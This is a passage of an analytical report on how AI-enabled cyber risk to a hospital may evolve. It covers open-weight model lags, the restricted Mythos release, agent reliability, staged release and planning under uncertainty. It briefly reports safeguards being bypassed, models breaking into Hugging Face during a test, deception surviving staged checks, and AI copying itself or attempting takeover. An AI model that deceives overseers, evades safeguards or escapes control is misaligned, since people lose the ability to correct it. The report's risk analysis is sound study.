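The hospital therefore faces attackers who are gaining last year's abilities while the leading developers are discovering new ones. The leaders' advantage can also protect the hospital while defenders have the better models, a period OpenAI calls the "defender's window". Pilz and colleagues expect this protection to weaken where performance reaches a ceiling, because the leaders then stop pulling ahead. They also doubt it would work well in biotechnology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a disease that a slightly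 weaker one helped to design.

### From spread to surprise

In planning, a surprise is a capability or harmful event that an organisation's current plan does not cover. The spread of capabilities could make surprises likelier because more users try more things. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers' tests can miss dangerous abilities, so some may become apparent only after a wide release. They also expect individuals and small research groups to explore a broader range of uses than companies do.

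Most of those uses are harmless, but a hospital's plan could easily miss some of the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described one in October 2026. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of some security fixes before users receive them in an update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim, and even a hospital that installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed.

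Wider access also means fewer users are observed. A company that runs a closed model can look for suspicious requests, ban the people making them and warn others about what they were trying to do. It can't do this when a criminal runs a model on their own computer, so the first sign of a new method may be a successful attack.

Finally, defenders have less time. An ability could appear in a laboratory, reach criminals and become outdated within a single three-year budget.

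### How much do extra actors matter?

Suppose that each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of causing a serious surprise in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each actor's chance, *p*, is 0.1%, the overall chance is about 0.5% with five actors and 39% with 500. Defences would have to cut *p* a hundredfold, to 0.001%, to lower the overall chance with 500 actors to 0.5%.

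However, the actors probably aren't independent. If they all use the same open-weight model, they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this year's model is good enough to break into hospitals. If it is, each actor has a 1% chance of succeeding. Otherwise, nobody succeeds. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success among 500 actors is about 10% instead of 39%. The average number of break-ins is the same, but they come in bunches of about five, which could be worse for a hospital whose emergency plan is to send patients to its neighbours.

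The actors also differ in skill. If five of them have a 0.1% chance each and the other 495 have a 0.001% chance each, the combined chance is only about 1%. Judging the danger by the number of actors exaggerates it if most newcomers are amateurs. But good models also do some of the work that used to require an expert, so the difference in skill may narrow as these models spread.

*N* is also hard to estimate. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more computation than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. Few of these organisations are likely to attack a hospital themselves, but nobody knows how many of the people who download their models might. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how risk could change with access than for estimating the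 risk.

### The time available for defence

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it.

Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The most advanced models are expensive, so governments can keep track of the few developers who make them. A fixed ability gets cheaper every year, so a government that wanted to contain it permanently would have to watch more and more people. She would rather delay its spread a little and use the time well.

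Suppose the hospital needs 18 months to build its defences and starts when the ability first appears. With a 12-month buffer, attackers have the ability for 6 months before the hospital is ready. Cutting the buffer to 4 months more than doubles that gap, to 14 months.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can do so by forecasting a dangerous ability before anyone has it. A reliable warning six months ahead would cut the hospital's 14-month gap to 8 months. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens. She suggested using it for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

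Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by when they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedies limit the damage afterwards. The hospital could take staff contact details off its website to make it harder for criminals to write convincing fake emails. It could require a second person's approval for access to sensitive records, so that one deceived employee can't give everything away. It could also practise working on paper. Bernardi and colleagues recommend repeatedly assessing the threat, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked.

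Some of these preparations take much less than 18 months. The hospital could remove the contact details this week and rehearse with paper records next month, though replacing old equipment might take years. When the buffer is short, it makes sense to start with the quick remedies, especially since paper records help against attacks that nobody predicted.

Toner doesn't claim this approach will always work. AI may advance too quickly, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also less hopeful about loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals with new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

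### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best available proxy for the buffer is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI measures this lag with 70 short security tasks and simulated networks that take many steps to attack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has compared GLM-5.2, Zhipu's June model, with earlier closed models. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into an index of general capability and has a separate index for cyber security.

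| Source | What it compared | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The latest figure for cyber security, which Epoch AI published on 16 October 2026, is six to seven months. At that pace, defences that take 18 months would arrive 11 to 12 months late.

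The lag is short, but it isn't clearly shrinking. AISI's results suggest that it narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag in general capability widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for.

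Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones, because both keep improving. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months, so they can manage tasks roughly half as long, but the length of those tasks keeps growing.

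None of these figures measures exactly how long defenders have. Criminals need time to put a new model to use, which gives defenders longer. But if criminals use stolen or resold access to a closed model, defenders have less time than the comparison with open models suggests.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic deliberately created an adaptation buffer when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing with organisations including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation to secure the world's most important software (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) summarised the reason as giving the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious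 flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Another closed model came close 16 days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI says that both models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. In mid-May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos had outperformed GPT-5.5 and completed a simulated attack that no model had managed before.

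Open-weight models took longer. On 26 June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interpreted the Five Eyes warning as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That fairly described where things were heading, but the models that criminals could download were still well behind.

Tests in July showed that Kimi K3 trailed the best models at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how models performed when given 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious result lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about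 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is most relevant to small organisations with weak security.

Zhipu followed with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks of testing with vetted security partners before publishing them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on Anthropic's behalf in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

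By Anthropic's account, its buffer lasted less than six months. But Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits if a rival's safeguards look poor, so its claim alone doesn't show that the two models are equal. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-August, and the lag of six to seven months reported by Epoch AI would put it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos. By that measure, open-weight models had not yet fully matched Mythos. However, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber security.

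Project Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but fixing them has been much slower. Our hospital was not a member, so it benefited only if its suppliers issued fixes and it installed them. If it began an 18-month security programme on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, it will finish in October 2027, about a year after Anthropic said that comparable models had arrived.

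### The case for wide access

Wide use makes it likelier that something goes wrong somewhere, but it can also reveal faults before they do much harm. Suppose a dictation tool gets one drug dose in 10,000 wrong, and each hospital dictates 2,000 doses a year. A single hospital would see an error about once every five years. If 500 hospitals used the tool, they would see about 100 errors in the first year and could warn one another.

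This argument works well for everyday failures of AI systems, which are usually small and which users have reason to report. It works badly for a dangerous pathogen, because the first case could start a catastrophe, and for crime, because criminals who discover that a model can break into hospital computer systems have no reason to report it.

Open-weight models can strengthen defenders too. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and the model's developer can't change or withdraw it later. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

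An open-weight model's capabilities are harder to conceal because outsiders can test it without the developer's permission. METR, by contrast, had to rely on what Anthropic chose to show it. The Firefox result supports openness, because Epoch AI published what it found and the browser's developers can now try to deliver fixes sooner. It is also a warning, because a criminal with the same model could have found the same weakness and kept quiet.

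Trying to stop the spread of AI capabilities would have its own drawbacks. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Governments could enforce those controls to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas a model's weights are a file that people can copy.

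This is a strong argument against trying to contain an ability permanently, but a weaker one against delaying its release for a few months, as Anthropic did. A delay helps if defenders use it to fix things, but it helps less if the organisations most at risk can't get the better tools and then face the same attackers half a year later. Anthropic has since opened Glasswing to applications from security teams, with three levels of access, which partly answers this objection.

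### Evidence that would separate the two effects

People will find more software flaws as capable models spread, whether wide access mainly produces surprises or mainly helps defenders, so the number of flaws found doesn't show which effect is larger. A rise in attacks, such as the one in autumn 2026, doesn't show this either, because closed models were improving at the same time and defenders may also have stopped more attacks.

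A record of who first discovers each new attack method, and how much harm it has done by then, would be more informative. If openness exposes faults early, researchers should discover a growing share of new methods before criminals use them. If it mainly produces surprises, more of the first reports should come from victims.

Researchers could also compare the programs that Project Glasswing's members checked before GLM-5.3 was available with similar programs they left unchecked. If the delay helped, attackers should since have exploited fewer serious flaws in the checked programs. Researchers would have to allow for the popularity of the members' products, which makes them unusually attractive targets.

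They could also compare how soon criminals start using a new open-weight model with how soon ordinary organisations install fixes that such models help produce. If only large technology firms are installing fixes faster, wide access can't be helping hospitals much.

All these comparisons will be difficult, because developers have no record of how their models are used on private computers, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Counts of attacks involving open-weight models will probably be too low, and they may get less complete as the models spread. A hospital can at least keep its own record by noting after every incident whether its plan covered what happened.

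## The case for expecting gradual improvement

People who expect AI risk to fall gradually mostly accept that AI systems will keep getting more capable, but they doubt that harm must grow with capability. Organisations usually take years to trust a new technology with serious work, and they find and fix many of its faults in that time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive.

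### Slow adoption gives people time to learn

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use them. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but it has little effect until users change how they work. Electric generators barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners reorganised the buildings and the work around electricity.

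Progress is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice. Better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, and data from those drives improves the software further. But this process took more than two decades, because developers could safely expand each round of testing only a little.

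Waymo's gradual rollout of self-driving cars has gone well so far. The company started with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are new and the weather is sunny. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same roads, according to Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026). Cruise, a rival that expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo's caution helped it win.

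They make a similar point about aviation, where companies in the early twentieth century competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost of doing so. Airlines and manufacturers that want to use AI today have to meet existing safety standards, because regulators can punish them if they don't.

Planes and cars are favourable examples, though, because a crash is obvious, investigators can usually find the cause, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and that regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. In our hospital, an AI tool that sets the wrong drug dose is more like a car crash. If doctors slowly lose the habit of checking diagnoses themselves, there may be no single event that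 prompts an investigation.

The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals took years to adopt official tools for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Meanwhile, doctors began asking ChatGPT about their cases without waiting for approval, and in one study the group cites, 76% of them were using it for clinical decisions. A hospital can therefore come to depend on AI without its board ever discussing it.

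The group's more serious objection is that AI developers can use a new model for their own research almost immediately, because they have skilled staff and few regulations to satisfy. Slow adoption in hospitals would not delay this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but that claim became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

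Narayanan and Kapoor also list ways their optimism could prove wrong. Competition might be so intense that companies deploy systems without proper oversight, one company might control so much that an accident there affects everybody, or an AI agent might escape from an obscure user and copy itself. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

### What the optimists conceded in 2026

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor launched a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they say they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.

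They do not concede that this would transform society quickly, because they still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They accept that AI may find drugs faster, but expect clinical trials to still take years unless somebody reforms them.

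They call resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. They regard training models to behave well as only one of many defences, and the 2025 essay uses fraudulent emails to explain why. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or for stealing passwords, but email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

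Kapoor and Narayanan give more specific proposals in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. For biological weapons, they propose closer tracking of dangerous materials and the DNA screening that Toner suggested.

Their most important concession, in the same essay, is that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. So slow adoption is a reason for optimism about accidents and job losses, but not about crime. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they name hospitals among the places at real risk.

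Their optimism about crime therefore depends on investment in resilience, which they say governments have been reluctant to make. A hospital that postpones its own defences because it expects the risk to fall makes that fall less likely.

### AI agents that fail too often

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, are often capable without being reliable. Skorburg illustrates the difference with a model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time. If it gets four independent attempts and needs only one success, it will almost always get one:

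1 − 0.2^4 = 99.8%

If it has to succeed all four times, the chance is much lower:

0.8^4 = 41%

Most benchmarks report the 80%. A hospital that wants an agent to book appointments is more interested in the 41%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave each model simulated customer-service requests and general research tasks, and ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail one time in five, and asked the agents how confident they were. Over that period, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. The agents became better at estimating their chances of success and broke fewer rules, but remained inconsistent from one run to the next.

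Part of that result may come from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability *p* scores (2*p* − 1)^2, so one that always fails gets a perfect 1 and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. If a model's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0. The study also covers only two benchmarks, and newer models have come out since.

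A later test suggests that the best models are still unreliable, though less so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but they answered every variant correctly four times out of four in only 85.8% of the groups on average. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People made mistakes too, and all four human testers were right on only 86 of 136 questions.

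Whether failures are predictable matters a great deal. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. It actually did so 85.8% of the time, which means its failures cluster in certain questions, mostly ones about images, so a hospital could learn to have a person handle those. Failures in tax work look harder to predict. Skorburg cites a test in which the best models were right 78% of the time on one attempt and 29% of the time on five in a row. Random errors would give almost exactly the same result (0.78^5 = 29%), so an accountant would have little idea which returns to check.

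This unreliability could limit harm in two ways. First, businesses keep agents under close supervision. In a survey that Skorburg cites, 68% of the agents that researchers could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Second, unreliability could make loss of control less likely. Skorburg argues that any AI takeover would need systems that could carry out a long plan, such as running a criminal business for months without getting caught. If such a plan had 100 steps and one failure would ruin it, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would complete the plan only 37% of the time.

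Criminals need much less reliability because they can try again. An attempt with an open-weight model cost AISI $1.19, so 70 attempts would cost about $83. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 97%, provided nobody noticed the failures. *Claw-Eval* (2026) shows the same asymmetry. When up to 60% of tool calls were made to fail or slow down, agents were almost as likely as before to succeed at least once in three attempts, but much less likely to succeed in all three.

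A second attempt can easily get past the faults in *Claw-Eval*, which were temporary, such as server errors and delays of a few seconds. But trying again doesn't always help. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that the five strongest agents fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when their tasks included hazards. Most of the drop came from tasks the agents could no longer do in any of four attempts. Real companies' networks are messy too, so attackers probably do worse in practice than in clean tests.

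Skorburg expects reliability to catch up eventually. If the success rate at each step of a 100-step plan rose from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of completing the plan would rise from 37% to 90%. Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes, which would further weaken the protection that unreliability provides.

More reliable agents wouldn't necessarily cause fewer everyday failures. If a hospital gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year and the agent gets one in 100 wrong, it makes ten errors. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable and the hospital therefore gives it 50,000 tasks, it makes 50 errors, and staff are probably checking its work less carefully. Skorburg worries most about organisations that rebuild their work around AI and then can't go back.

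Agents' unreliability, like the limited capabilities described in METR's review, helps explain why the risk may be low today. But it is a poor reason to expect the risk to fall, because developers are working hard to make agents reliable.

### Releasing systems in stages

Staged release is the most practical version of learning through use. A developer or buyer starts with a few users and close supervision, fixes the faults that appear, and only then gives more people access or gives the system more independence. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and its three-stage process of November 2026 applies the same approach to work inside the company.

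A hospital could let one ward use an AI tool for drug doses while a pharmacist checks every dose. If the tool makes no serious errors in *n* doses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. It would need about 300 doses without a serious error to show that the rate is below one in 100, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000.

At 2,000 doses a year, one hospital would need 15 years to collect 30,000 records, and the supplier would have replaced the underlying model many times by then. If 500 hospitals pooled their records, as in the dictation example, they could collect 30,000 in 11 days. Aviation has learned so much from its accidents partly because airlines share what they find, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend similar incident reporting for AI agents.

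Small trials can't reveal much about very rare failures, and people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. After a plane crash, the rest of the industry can read the investigators' report and change its aircraft. People might not get a second attempt with an AI system that nobody can stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it much power. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let a similar system run a factory.

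A staged approach works for a system that merely makes mistakes, but one that behaved well until it had enough power would pass all the early stages. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and similar controls are useful for gaining time while AI is close to human ability, but doubts they would work on systems far more capable than people. Models' ability to recognise tests makes deception harder to detect.

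Harms that are survivable on their own might together cause a catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes a fairly reassuring future in which change is slow enough for people to follow and no single actor dominates the world. He argues that harms such as cyber attacks, disinformation and unemployment could still make one another worse. A hospital can recover from a week without computers, but it would struggle if the same week brought an epidemic and false rumours about the treatment. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves aside most of the ways AI might help.

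### Defences that stronger attackers can't wear down

AI can help defenders directly. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using it to strengthen systems before an attack, to detect and investigate break-ins, and to automate the response. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. These programs were free for anyone to use, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

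Defenders who find a flaw still have to fix it before attackers exploit it, a race that mathematical proofs could sometimes avoid. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude, in a project with Theorem, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). A test runs a program on some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input within stated limits, and a computer checks each step of the reasoning. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first because the original code didn't have the property.

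For decades, people have been able to prove that code is free of certain errors, but the work was extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If AI makes these proofs much faster to produce, defenders gain protection that better attackers can't easily overcome. An attacker with a better model may find a flaw that earlier tests missed, but can't find a memory error in code that has been proven to have none.

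Each proof covers only the property somebody chose to prove, under the conditions they stated. For example, one of Anthropic's results is that certain test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the software in use. The hospital would benefit only if its suppliers adopted the verified versions, and even then an employee could give a password to a convincing caller.

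### Risk that rises first and falls later

The more cautious optimists expect AI risk to get worse before it gets better. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of land invasions and cyber attacks to study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In these models, the extra investment helps attackers when both sides are investing little, but helps defenders when both are investing a lot.

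A simplified version of the cyber model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. Attackers can use a flaw if they have found it and defenders haven't fixed it. If defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws they find, the expected number that attackers can use is

100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

AI tools that make searching easier raise *p* for both sides:

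| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 70% | 21 | 46 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

When defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger peaks when tools find 50% of flaws, then almost disappears as tools improve, because few flaws are left that only attackers know about. In this version, better tools eventually reduce the danger only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix only half, it never falls. Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people fixed them, so the right-hand column may currently be closer to the truth for many organisations.

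The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws. If programmers use AI to write new code faster than anyone can check it, they will keep adding flaws, and the peak could come later or not at all. Proofs like those for the 123 libraries would help, because developers could require them before releasing new code.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) derives a similar curve in a different way, for catastrophes that could end civilisation. In its model, the yearly chance of catastrophe rises as technology advances and falls as people give up consumption for safety. Poor societies spend little on safety because they need the money for other things. As people get richer, an extra pound adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share on safety. If that spending is effective enough, the yearly risk eventually falls.

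In the model, faster growth can make a catastrophe less likely overall. Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the yearly risk is 1%. The total risk is about 18% if the stage lasts 20 years, but just under 10% if faster growth shortens it to 10.

This holds only if moving faster doesn't itself add much danger. If moving twice as fast left safeguards so far behind that the yearly risk rose to 2.5%, the total risk over ten years would be about 22%, which is worse than going slowly. Amodei's call to slow down rests on a similar worry. The fall in risk also depends on society choosing its safety spending sensibly, but rival developers may each leave that spending to the others.

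History offers some support for expecting risk to rise and then fall. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the early internet briefly gave attackers an enormous advantage, when 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline. Browser makers and software companies later improved their products, tested them automatically and paid people who reported flaws. But those attackers didn't have tools that doubled in ability every few months. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier ones.

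People who expect AI risk to rise and then fall, apparently including the Five Eyes agency heads, make the same forecast for the next few years as people who expect it to get steadily worse. If the danger to hospitals peaks in four years, it will still be rising throughout our hospital's three-year budget, so the hospital should fix its old systems now whichever group is right.

The two groups would disagree about longer commitments. A hospital that expects the risk to keep rising might sign a ten-year contract for round-the-clock monitoring. One that expects a peak would prefer three years with an option to renew, and would be slower to ban useful tools permanently. Neither model gives a date for the peak, and it may come years later for a hospital than for a large technology company that can repair its own software. One useful sign that the risk has peaked would be that skilled testers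 with the latest AI tools find fewer serious flaws in the hospital's systems each year, even as the tools improve.

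## The case for planning without one expected direction

Fixing its old systems would help the hospital whether AI risk keeps rising or peaks in a few years. Some planners deliberately look for measures like this that would work tolerably well in either case, without trying to settle which will happen.

Planning without one expected direction is recommended for deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on how likely different futures are or on how the thing they are planning for works. A hospital can reasonably rely on a forecast of next winter's flu admissions because it has decades of records. It has no such records for AI agents that break into networks.

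*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) argues that planners who insist on a forecast under these conditions tend either to argue about the forecast and never choose a plan, or to settle on a forecast and trust it too much. The paper proposes starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which that plan fails.

### Robust Decision Making

Their method, Robust Decision Making, came out of RAND around the year 2000 and builds on Assumption-Based Planning. In the older method, people have to imagine how an assumption might fail. In the newer one, a computer tries hundreds or thousands of combinations, including many that nobody would have thought of. In outline:

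1. The people affected by a decision agree on their goals and options, then list plausible futures.
2. Analysts test every option in every future.
3. They work out what the failures have in common.
4. They use this to improve the options, test them again and choose one that holds up in a wide range of futures.
5. They set signposts, and decide in advance what to change when one appears.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, tried planning for many possible futures in 2007. Its existing plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them. The failures occurred when rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the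 ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than the agency expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan did fairly well.

The agency then considered taking the same first steps but checking every five years whether demand was outrunning supply, and acting if the gap grew too large. That cut the failures to about 30. Recycling more water and storing more from wet years cut the failures to 25, and the agency chose this version. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported it.

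These figures come from a computer model. Failure in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, because nobody claimed the futures were equally likely. There is also little evidence about how such plans turn out in the long run. In *Tough enough?* (2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, Mogensen and Thorstad note that evaluations have looked at how people use and perceive its tools.

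Another of RAND's cases shows more clearly what can go wrong with a single forecast. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about compensation, and Congress renewed it.

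### Choosing a plan without probabilities

Suppose the hospital is comparing three security plans. The basic plan covers routine maintenance. The staged plan adds a second copy of patient records now and round-the-clock monitoring if signposts appear. The full plan buys everything at once. This table gives invented three-year costs in millions of pounds, including both the hospital's spending and the harm from attacks:

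| Plan | Risk falls | Risk stays level | Risk rises steadily | Risk jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Staged | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Full | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

A cautious board might choose the plan with the best worst case. That is the full plan, which never costs more than £6 million. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods from climate economics, says this kind of rule is often too conservative.

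The board could instead compare the plans by regret, the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have cost. The largest regret is £4 million for both the basic plan, if risk jumps, and the full plan, if risk falls. The staged plan's largest regret is £2 million, so a board that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose the staged plan.

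Or the board could count the futures in which each plan is good enough. If it tolerates up to £2 million of regret, the staged plan passes in all four futures and each of the others passes in three.

Counting the futures in which a plan is *best* sounds similar but has a flaw, which Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate by comparison with elections. Suppose a staged plan is best in six of ten futures and the basic plan is best in the other four. If someone proposes a second, nearly identical staged plan, the two might each be best in three futures. The basic plan would then win without having improved.

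None of these rules requires the board to say which future is most likely, and they don't necessarily lead to a moderate plan. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranked climate policies by their largest regret across 100 model structures, and found that allowing for uncertainty about model structure favoured faster cuts in emissions.

### What a government would need in an AI crisis

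In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues, who object to how British officials screen AI risks, tried out an alternative based on the same principles. They argue that it is easier to say what a government would have to do in a crisis than how likely the crisis is. For example, officials may not know how likely an unreleased AI model is to copy itself onto rented computers, but they can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

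The pilot covers four classes of threat. Within each class, the team built scenarios from three yes-or-no dimensions:

| Threat class | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
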